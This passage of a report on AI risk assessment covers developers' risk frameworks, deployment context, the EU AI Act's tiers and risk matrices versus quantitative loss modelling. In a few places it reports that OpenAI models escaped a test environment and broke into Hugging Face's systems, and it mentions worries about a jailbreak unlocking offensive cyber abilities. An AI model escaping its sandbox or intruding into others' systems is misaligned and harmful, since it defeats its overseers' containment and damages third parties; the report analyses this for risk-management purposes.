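OpenAI put manipulation back on its published lists of risks in May 2026, in the document it wrote for regulators. But it estimates severity and probability only for the other three categories. It has not defined levels of manipulative ability, and it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. A developer can therefore list a risk but do little to assess it before release.

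Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 policy because, after consulting experts, it considered the risk "not yet sufficiently understood", according to the Future of Life Institute. The same policy treated cyber operations as an emerging risk under evaluation. The 2026 policy has no threshold for either and gives no reason. For cyberattacks, the high severity floor may be part of the reason, since an attack can cost billions without destabilising the world.

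Another reason OpenAI tracks cyber capabilities is that a model good at hacking might get around the company's test environments and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to control. Something close to this happened in 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had placed a model there.

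Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still has to deal with the risk. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, then suspended access because of a US export-control directive. Officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that could unlock offensive cyber capabilities. Anthropic disputed this, and the government eventually lifted the restrictions. The company then published a separate framework for grading jailbreaks by severity. Its main policy therefore understates how much attention it pays to cyberattacks.

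### Child safety, self-harm and bias

All three companies deal with less extreme harms elsewhere. OpenAI mentions a wider set of safety measures and research on bias and users' emotional well-being. Google refers to its general responsibility practices, and Anthropic to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Some of this work is published separately. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a community safety report with new protections for teenagers.

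The typical test before a release is simpler than those for biological weapons. The developer sends the model prompts about subjects such as self-harm or the sexual exploitation of children and counts how often the answers break the company's rules. To test for bias, the developer can change only the name or sex of the person in a question and compare the answers. Developers usually report the results in a few rows of the system card.

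These harms are less visible partly because the main frameworks attach no consequences to them. OpenAI promises not to release a model with a "High" capability for biological weapons until it has sufficient safeguards, but none of the three frameworks specifies how many bad answers about self-harm would delay a release. A company may have such a limit internally, but outsiders cannot use these frameworks to check whether the company kept to it.

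Developers of narrower systems have less freedom to choose. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require the provider of a hiring tool to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum number of victims, so the provider will have to include discrimination even though it does not cause deaths.

### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

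A short list of risks is safer if the developer keeps looking for risks to add. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some companies study how people use their models after release and consult experts in fields outside the current list. Meta's framework describes workshops where experts try to think of new catastrophic outcomes. If they find any, the company designs new tests. Signatories of the EU Code are also supposed to include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for a particular ability.

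The Future of Life Institute compared developers' safety frameworks as they stood in late 2025 and found most efforts to identify new risks weak. Anthropic specified no pre-release measures for finding new areas of risk. Google promised to keep looking for them but described no formal method for choosing which risk domains to assess. xAI had no explicit process, and the Institute found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

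Two of the companies have since revised their documents. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report must include the company's criteria for choosing threat models. Google lists the materials it draws on, including internal taxonomies and outside research, but still does not explain how it used them to choose its four domains.

The Institute gives Anthropic and OpenAI some credit for red teams and for bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. These methods probably uncover more new ways to cause known harms than new kinds of harm, because someone looking for a way around a safeguard already knows what it is meant to prevent. Studying how people use a model can reveal more surprising harms, but by then the model is already in use.

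OpenAI once had a more ambitious approach. The 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework included a process for identifying unknown risks, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Mowshowitz complained that the 2025 version replaced this process with a plan to revise the framework once new risks become known. Mowshowitz argues that listing dangers one by one can work for systems that do only what people can anticipate, but will fail for a system more capable than the people making the list. A developer can hardly set a threshold for a danger it has not imagined, but it can set aside time and staff for open-ended testing and publish the findings.

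OpenAI had anticipated the kind of risk involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Its 2025 framework mentioned models that might bypass sandboxes (closed test environments), and Domino and Weedon note that an internal team had identified an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May. The company needed better containment and a quicker response more than it needed a longer list of risks. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that goes beyond the current framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

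### Whose harms count

Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, argue that companies present their lists of risks as if risk were an objective property of a model, when people have chosen what to name, measure and address. A list serves the company's needs, such as setting priorities and complying with regulations, and can also influence which risks the public thinks are important.

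Domino and Weedon also think that the technical vocabulary affects who gets to solve the problem. If a risk is described as being inside the model, developers and the specialists who test it seem the obvious people to deal with it. People then pay less attention to the rights of those affected, who is accountable and what remedy victims can get. Domino and Weedon point out that many people blamed a "rogue" agent for the Hugging Face break-in, although an independent investigation described several human design decisions that contributed to it.

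A year earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had argued for treating severe risks separately. It says that many developers already have policies for a broad range of risks, and that the frontier frameworks add scrutiny for dangers that ordinary risk management may not handle. The nuclear energy and finance industries also reserve special precautions for exceptional risks. If a harm is irreversible, a company cannot wait for complaints and then fix the product. The Forum adds that countries generally agree about these risks, while cultural differences may affect how people see other risks.

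This is a good argument for an additional layer, but it depends on the ordinary layer working, and outsiders can see much less of the ordinary layer. The point about agreement is weaker. An international rule about pandemics is easier to write than one about discrimination, but that does not make discrimination less harmful.

The units used to measure severity also affect which risks developers assess. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. If governments used a model that wrongly rejected a million asylum applications, only the resulting deaths, grave injuries and economic losses would count toward severity, and someone would first have to trace them to the model.

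## How the deployment context changes a system's risk

The developers' short lists name dangers that a model might pose, but most harms also depend on the deployment context, which covers who uses a system, for what, with what access, and whom it affects. The pharmacy's chatbot would be much less dangerous behind the counter, even with the same trained network, because a pharmacist would notice if it gave an adult dose for a feverish child.

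Golpayegani and colleagues describe a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that records each use of AI under five headings. One covers the AI model itself, and the other four cover people and planet, economic context, data and input, and task and output.

### Purpose, people and scale

A system's purpose determines which harms are possible. If translation software makes a mistake for a tourist, the tourist might order the wrong meal. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give translation software used for messages between a transport control centre and drivers as an example of a high-risk system.

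Users mainly affect the likelihood of harm, because they differ in how often they catch errors and how often they try to cause harm. People who are affected without using the system can't check its output, and their circumstances change how severe the harm is. For example, a drug dose that is harmless to an adult can put a child in hospital.

Scale multiplies the expected number of injuries. The chatbot that injured two people a month when it answered 100,000 questions would injure about 100 a month when it answered five million, if customers behaved the same way. Scale can also make a single event worse, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. One bad update could give every branch the same wrong dose on the same morning, whereas pharmacists make different mistakes on different days.

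### Tools, human review and reversibility

A pharmacy chatbot that only writes text can do little until a person acts on what it writes. If it can also place orders, the wrong tablets may arrive without anyone having checked them against the customer's question. Each added permission can remove a step at which somebody would have stopped an error, which makes harm more likely. Permissions also affect severity, because a chatbot with access to the whole customer database can leak every record, while one limited to a single customer's record can leak only that one.

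Human review lowers the likelihood of harm only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to disagree. Someone who must approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. Khlaaf borrows a list of nine roles for the "human in the loop", the person a company places inside an automated process. Correcting the system is one role. Others include creating friction, providing accountability and being a "warm body". A developer who counts human review as a safeguard should therefore specify what the reviewer is meant to do.

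The European Commission's draft gives a good example of review that has little effect in practice. A background-checking tool labels some job applicants "high risk", and a busy employer may reject them before a caseworker has opened their files.

An error is more severe when it is harder to reverse. A fatal overdose is therefore more severe than the deletion of files that engineers can restore from a backup. Even an error that is easy to reverse can become permanent if nobody discovers it in time. For example, an employer can reconsider an applicant whom its software wrongly rejected only if somebody notices the error while the job is still open.

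### Forms of access

Developers often give a new model to their own staff first. Few people can misuse it at that stage, and the company can switch it off. However, staff may use the model before its safeguards are ready and may connect it to valuable code and computers. Keeping a model away from the public also does not fully protect outsiders, since the Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment.

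Giving trusted testers access to a system adds a little exposure but gives the developer evidence about its risks. The developer knows who the testers are and can withdraw their access. However, testers differ from the public. A security specialist paid to attack a chatbot probably won't use it the way a frightened parent looking for help at night would.

Anyone can use a public interface, including people who want to do harm, so both accidents and misuse become more likely. But the developer still runs the model and so can filter answers, look for patterns of abuse, ban accounts and correct a fault for all users at once.

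A developer loses most of its control over a model if it publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's filters, or train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't recall the copies if somebody finds a serious problem later. Before publishing the weights, the developer should assess the model as though it had no external safeguards and a skilled person had tried to remove the internal ones.

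Open weights can reduce some risks. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records away from an outside company, and independent researchers can examine the model more closely. The safest form of access therefore depends on the hazard. Open weights are by far the worst option if the concern is that the model could help someone make biological weapons, but they may be the best for keeping medical records confidential.

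### How the AI Act classifies uses

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, which is one part of the deployment context. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is responsible for classifying it. The provider first checks that the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which excludes some ordinary automation.

Next, the provider checks whether the Act bans the use. The European Commission lists nine prohibited practices:

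- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
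- generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent

Several of these have exceptions, and what they cover can depend on small distinctions. For example, software that monitors a driver for signs of fatigue does not count as emotion recognition, because the Commission treats fatigue as a physical state.

If the use is legal, the provider checks whether the system is high-risk under Article 6, which lists two ways a system can qualify. The first is that the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. Software that keeps a surgical robot safe is a typical example.

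The other way is through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas is not high-risk under the annex unless its particular use is listed. For example, a tool that compares CVs with a job description and recommends applicants to an employer is high-risk, but according to the European Commission's draft, a tool is not high-risk if it makes the same comparison to help an applicant improve a CV before sending it.

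Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system if it is meant only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files

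None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work. Requiring a person to approve each output doesn't exempt a system either. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the provider's decision and impose penalties.

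Article 50 adds transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine and marking AI-generated content. A high-risk system may have these duties as well. The Act requires little or nothing for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters.

General-purpose models have separate rules that don't depend on a particular use. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Its developer must then assess and reduce risks such as those in the EU's Code of Practice. The rule is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before it has any customers. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better training methods can make a model more dangerous without using more computation.

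Some of the Act's dates changed in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT. The timeline from the European Parliament now looks like this:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| The first eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
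| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking duties for certain content generators already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| The ninth prohibition, on sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules generally apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

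### A borderline case in recruitment

Suppose an employer buys software that reads CVs, sorts their contents into fields and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. The Act doesn't ban this software, and it isn't part of a regulated product, but it helps with recruitment, which Annex III covers. The European Commission's draft still exempts an almost identical system, because organising CVs is a limited task with no material effect on who gets the job.

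The difficulty arises when a recruiter searches the software for people with five years' experience and it returns twelve names. On screen, this could look much the same as a tool that the Commission classes as high-risk elsewhere in the draft. That tool searches online profiles and an agency's own CV database for criteria such as years of experience, then generates a shortlist.

The most sensible dividing line is whether the software judges the applicants. A search that returns every CV with "5" or more in the experience field, in alphabetical order, only retrieves records. If the software estimates experience from vague descriptions or puts the "best match" first, it is evaluating people. The Commission says that scoring or ranking is more than a narrow procedural task, and such an evaluation may also count as profiling, which would rule out every exemption. On this reading, a provider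 could turn an exempt product into a high-risk one by adding a button that sorts results by relevance.

Selling the ranking function as a separate module would not help, because the Commission's draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system. The draft isn't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

None of these steps depends on how often the software is wrong. A carefully tested ranking tool is still high-risk, while an unreliable pharmacy chatbot may be subject only to transparency requirements, unless it counts as a medical device. The tier therefore shows how strictly the law treats a use, and is a poor substitute for an estimate of risk.

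Canada's questionnaire for federal projects takes more account of how a system works than a fixed list of uses does. Irigoyen and colleagues report that its questions cover data sources, the algorithm's logic, privacy, bias and human fallbacks. A Level I project needs only basic documentation, while a Level IV project also needs plain-language explanations, a way for people to override the system and yearly recertification. This approach gives project teams more reason to improve a design, but the result depends on candid answers.

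Being in the EU's high-risk tier also brings a lot of paperwork. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements. Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering or research classified them and found that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most require the company to follow a process or produce a document, and one requires the instructions to include the provider's contact details. Some of this paperwork is useful, since an applicant with a complaint needs to know whom to contact, but a developer could complete much of it without learning anything about how its model fails.

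### Operational design domains

Engineers who work on self-driving cars write down the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in clear weather. They call this description an operational design domain. Evidence that a car is safe in those conditions doesn't show that it is safe in a city or in snow.

In 2023, Khlaaf proposed extending these domains to other AI systems, including general-purpose models. The description would have five categories:

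- the application, such as health, law or transport
- users and other people involved, including those whose data the system uses and those who label it
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which a problem arises, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
- assets, such as data, money and computing power

The assessor chooses an application and a level of detail, then goes through every category and looks for hazards that arise when the categories interact. For each hazard, the assessor records what triggers it and what it could lead to, then follows the usual loop of estimating the risk, adding safeguards and estimating again.

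In one of Khlaaf's examples, a program that looks for skin cancer is trained on data that leaves out some groups. The trigger is its use on darker skin, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. The developer could collect better data or restrict the domain to the skin tones it has tested. The restriction would prevent some missed cancers but leave other patients without the tool.

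For the pharmacy, the domain might be limited to written questions in English from adults about non-prescription medicines for their own use. Questions about children, pregnancy or a suspected overdose would fall outside it and go to a pharmacist. Writing this down exposes a gap in the original design. A car can detect rain with sensors, but the chatbot has to ask whether the patient is a child.

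The method can become unmanageable if people follow it literally. Even within one application, Khlaaf's eight groups of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset give 1,064 combinations before the assessor has considered any vectors. Assessors will have to decide which combinations deserve attention, and they may overlook the same ones they would have missed without the list. Khlaaf also leaves open how to determine the probabilities, so the method is better at finding hazards than at measuring them.

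### One model in three deployments

Suppose three companies license the same language model. The first offers it to the public as a chatbot, the second uses it to score job applicants, and the third lets it write code and run commands on the servers its customers use.

| Deployment | Main harms | People exposed | Evidence needed | Legal tier in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Dangerous advice, encouragement of self-harm, help with fraud | Users, including children and people in crisis; victims of misuse | Tests with varied users and long conversations, attacks by red teams, monitoring after release | Transparency duties, if the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses |
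| Hiring screen | Unfair rejection, invasion of privacy | Applicants, who may not know how the software scored them | Comparisons of similar applicants from different groups, checks that scores predict job performance, observation of recruiters | High-risk under Annex III |
| Coding agent | Deleted data, outages, leaked passwords | The company's customers and anyone who relies on them | Trials on a copy of the servers, attacks using instructions hidden in files, tests of permissions and backups | Usually outside the high-risk tier |

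Suppose the model occasionally invents a plausible detail. In the chatbot, it might state a wrong fact about a medicine, which some users will check. In the hiring screen, it might invent a two-year gap in someone's career. The recruiter sees only a low score and the applicant gets a standard rejection, so neither may ever discover the error. The coding agent might wrongly assume that a folder of live records contains old copies, and delete it. The company would notice within minutes, and the severity would depend largely on its backups. A test that measures how often the model invents details would give the same result for all three companies.

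The hiring screen's risk also depends on scale. A biased recruiter affects one employer's vacancies, but if hundreds of employers buy the same screen, an applicant it underrates may be rejected by all of them.

The coding agent's legal tier is surprisingly low for a system that could shut down a company in seconds. Under the European Commission's draft, AI counts as a safety component of critical infrastructure only if it directly protects against physical harm to people or property. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but tools that handle fault reports or predict network load do not. An agent that does routine maintenance probably wouldn't qualify either. That may be reasonable for a law concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, but a developer that allocated its testing budget by legal tier would spend too little on the agent.

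### When the model has no fixed context

Assessing risk by deployment context assumes that somebody knows how the system will be used. Developers of general-purpose models can object that they don't know this. Their customers may use a model for poetry, tax returns and medical notes, and will later find new uses, so the developers could never finish assessing every possible context.

Khlaaf accepts that evaluating such a model without a defined domain is intractable, but concludes that assessors should evaluate one application at a time. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Developers can likewise assess the uses they advertise and those they can reasonably expect, and leave other uses to the organisations that deploy the model.

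The AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and the organization that uses it. According to the European Commission's draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the product screening job applicants. If the provider has consistently excluded hiring and an employer uses the system to screen applicants anyway, the employer takes on the provider's duties.

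This works fairly well for the hiring screen, because the employer knows the jobs and the applicants far better than the developer does. It works less well for the pharmacy, which understands medicines but can't inspect the training data and may not have anyone who can test a language model. The developer needs to tell such customers what it tested and where the model failed. Otherwise, each company may assume the other has checked children's doses.

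Developers can't rely on deployers to assess the risk of deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon also chooses the context in which the system is used, and won't carry out a risk assessment. The developer has to test for such hazards itself, under the most permissive form of access it plans to offer.

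## Estimating severity and likelihood

Once a developer has identified how a system could hurt people in a particular deployment, assessors must judge how severe each harm would be and how often it would happen. They commonly score severity and frequency on short scales, then look up the pair of scores in a table. Others try to estimate deaths, dollars and probabilities directly. The two methods can rank the same risks in opposite orders.

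### What assessors score

A severity score usually combines how many people a harm affects, whether they recover, and who they are. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts a five-level scale from the UK's National Health Service. An injury is low severity if it adds one to three days to a hospital stay, medium if it adds four to fifteen, and high if it adds more than fifteen. The top level covers deaths, multiple permanent injuries and incidents that affect many patients.

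The scale's top level has no upper limit, so one death and 10,000 deaths both score "very high". Frontier developers need to distinguish between those outcomes, though hospitals rarely do. The developer of a hiring tool needs a different scale altogether, because counting days in hospital doesn't capture the harm of unfairly rejecting a job applicant.

Developers estimate how likely a harm is from how many people they expect to use the system, how often they expect people to try to misuse it, how it behaves in tests, and what has gone wrong before. All of this evidence has gaps. For example, a developer can forecast its number of customers but usually can't find out how many attacks criminals are planning.

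Tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, a developer who runs 3,000 test conversations still has about a 5% chance of seeing none. So 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer can't rule out a rate of about one in 1,000. At that rate, a system that holds five million conversations a month would give 5,000 dangerous answers.

Past incidents are less useful for estimating AI risk than they would be in an older industry. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) notes that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. It makes an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. But that limit comes from years when models were less capable, so it is a weak guide to the risk from the next release.

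Assessors also have to decide whether to measure likelihood per question or per month. Before it had any safeguards, the pharmacy's chatbot injured an average of two people a month while answering 100,000 questions. That is 0.00002 injuries per question, a "very low" frequency on the scale that Vatanpour and colleagues use. But the chance of at least one injury in a given month is about 86%, which is "very high" on the same scale. Both figures are correct, so an assessor who wants a low rating can get one by measuring injuries per question.

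Car makers have the same problem when they score hazardous situations under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers rank each situation for severity, exposure (how often drivers meet it) and controllability, and the sum of the ranks determines how strict the development process must be. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that engineers may measure exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by the share of operating time it takes up. If perception software misses pedestrians at dusk, the two measures could give different ranks, because dusk comes every day but takes up little of the time a car spends on the road. Lowering one borderline score can move a product from the strictest level to the second strictest, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

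### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Its designer gives each cell a priority in advance, often shown as a colour. In Vatanpour and colleagues' version, red risks need immediate action, orange ones need attention and a control process, yellow ones need monitoring, and green ones need only the usual controls. The assessor scores a risk, finds its cell and reads off the priority. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, using a matrix brings the main risks to senior managers' attention without swamping them with less significant ones.

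Many organisations work out the priority by multiplying the two scores. Suppose a developer uses this scale:

| Score | Chance over ten years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Under 100 |
| 2 | 10% to 50% | 100 to 9,999 |
| 3 | Over 50% | 10,000 or more |

A risk is green if its severity score multiplied by its likelihood score is 1 or 2, yellow if the product is 3 or 4, and red if it is 6 or 9. The developer then scores two hypothetical risks, an engineered epidemic (risk A) and a series of hospital outages (risk B).

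| Risk | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Scores | Product | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 100,000 | 1 × 3 | 3 (yellow) | 9,000 |
| B | 60% | 500 | 3 × 2 | 6 (red) | 300 |

A developer who prioritised risks by colour would deal with B first, although A's expected death toll is 30 times higher. The result is also sensitive to small changes in likelihood. If the chance of A rose from 9% to 10%, its product would double and it would turn red too.

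Much of the trouble comes from multiplying the scores. Krisper explains that scores like these are ordinal, so, like places in a race, they show the order of the risks but not the distance between them. Risk A would kill 200 times as many people as risk B, but its severity score is only one and a half times as high. Adding or multiplying such scores therefore has no defined meaning.

A similar reversal can occur under a real standard, as in an example Krisper retells about fuel leaks scored with a US military risk matrix. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top score for frequency, but the second gets a higher score for severity and so a higher priority, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds over a week.

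### Cox's critique

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that the errors come from the grid itself, so they would remain even if a designer coloured the cells by hand instead of multiplying.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proof, plots severity and likelihood on axes from 0 to 1 and treats risk as their product. All points with the same risk then lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe harm has to be less likely to carry the same risk. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow the curve. Wherever two cells of different colours share an edge, some points in the higher-priority cell carry less risk than some points in the lower-priority one.

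Cox then asked what a matrix could still do reliably, and set three conditions:

- every red point must carry more risk than every green point
- a rise in severity and likelihood must not take a hazard straight from green to red without passing through another colour
- equal risks must get the same colour, at least where red and green are concerned

For a 3 × 3 matrix with three colours, only one design meets all of these. Every cell in the lowest band of likelihood or severity is green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the rest are yellow. This is a concern for catastrophic risks, because a hazard in the lowest band of likelihood is green however many people it could kill, so risk A would be green.

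Matrices perform worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, as one would expect in any field that has worked to prevent its worst accidents. Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, and that a 2 × 2 matrix divides each axis at 0.5. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated medium because one score is high, but its risk (likelihood times severity) is only 0.035. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, although its risk is 0.14, four times as much. In this example, every hazard rated medium carries less risk than every hazard rated low. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because a manager would do better choosing at random than following the ratings.

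Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. The categories also don't show where to spend money, because a red risk may be very expensive to reduce while a cheap fix could eliminate a yellow one.

### Replies to Cox

*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) proposed logarithmic scales, in which each band covers values several times larger than the band below. If each band covers values ten times larger, adding the scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying likelihood by severity. For example, a chance of 0.1% to 1% might score one point, 1% to 10% two, and 10% to 100% three. One to ten deaths would score one point, and each tenfold increase would add another. Risk A now scores 2 + 6 = 8 and risk B scores 3 + 3 = 6, so A ranks higher.

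This is an improvement, but still coarse. Two risks with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold, and a risk with a total one point higher than another's can actually be smaller. If the scores are right, a risk with a total two points higher is always larger. Logarithmic scales are also easy to misread. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

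Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were generally rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, a pattern that should make a risk matrix rank risks wrongly. Yet the matrix's colour categories ranked these risks correctly. The green category included risks that differed a thousandfold, but the researchers found risks ranked in the wrong order only after they generated extra data points to fill a gap.

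The test was fairly easy, because the researchers had assigned the severities themselves, in factors of ten that matched the categories of the matrix. The ranking of risks also depends heavily on those numbers. HIV has a severity of 100,000 and Epstein-Barr virus a severity of 100, but Epstein-Barr was so common among donors that its calculated risk is 90, compared with 0.1 for HIV. Someone who thought HIV was a million times worse than Epstein-Barr, instead of a thousand times, would rank HIV as the greater risk. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep using matrices to start discussions, but should not make decisions by colour alone.

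People discussing the same risk may score it very differently. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after lengthy reflection. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom acknowledge. Better bands would not solve this problem, and people with different worldviews may well disagree about probabilities too.

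### Expected loss

The obvious alternative to scoring is to estimate the quantities themselves. An assessor lists the scenarios, multiplies the frequency of each by its loss, and adds up the results:

expected loss = (frequency₁ × loss₁) + (frequency₂ × loss₂) + …

With invented figures, a company that lets a coding agent work on its servers might get this:

| Scenario | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
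|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files, and engineers restore them | 20 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| The agent causes an outage | 0.5 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| The agent leaks the customer database | 0.01 | $50 million | $500,000 |

The total is $1 million a year. Unlike a product of ordinal scores, it has a unit, so the company can compare it with the cost of better backups. But half of it comes from a leak that the company expects once a century and has probably never seen. If the leak actually happens three times a century, the total doubles.

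Cybersecurity firms already have a leading method of this kind, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which gives results as an expected loss per year. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that data is scarcest on rare but costly events, because many organisations keep their breaches private and attackers don't report their attempts.

An expected loss also doesn't show how losses are spread. A small company might survive losing $1 million every year but go bankrupt if it lost $50 million once. Assessors can therefore state the chance of exceeding a particular loss, such as a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in a year.

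### Event chains

For misuse, nobody can look up how often the worst scenario happens. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, break it into parts that specialists can estimate separately:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, an assessor multiplies the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the previous one. An attacker skilled enough to break into a network is also more likely than most to stay hidden there, so multiplying the averages for all attackers would give too low an answer.

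Suppose a developer wants to know how much damage criminals could do to clinics by using its model for ransomware attacks. All the numbers are invented, and the low and high values are half and double the central value.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups using the model | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 5% | 10% | 20% |
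| Chance of taking control, once inside | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of locking the data, once in control | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| **Damage per year** | **$25,000** | **$1.6 million** | **$102 million** |

Even if an assessor estimated every line to within a factor of two, which would be very good, the high answer would still be about 4,000 times the low one.

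The extremes are unlikely if the errors are unrelated, because all six estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Assessors allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and extends by the same factor above and below its central estimate. The 90% range for the damage is then roughly $0.3 million to $8.7 million, still a thirtyfold spread. The average is about $2.7 million, well above the central estimate, because the high damage values lie much further from the centre than the low ones.

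In practice, the errors are probably related. If the model is better at hacking than the assessor thinks, several estimates in the table are too low at once, so the range widens again towards the extremes.

A range this wide is precise enough for a developer that would accept $500 million of damage a year, but not for one with a limit of $2 million. Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than estimates of total damage. A safeguard that halves the attackers' chance of getting into the network halves the damage at every point in the range, so the developer can learn which safeguard works best without knowing the total.

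*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It first estimates the risk with little or no use of AI, then how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. For a ransomware attack on smaller businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. Because human panels are slow, the study also used language models to play the part of experts and supply estimates at scale.

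The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. But the disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, which suggests that estimates are least reliable for the most capable models, where accuracy matters most. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure only a third of its size.

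The language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

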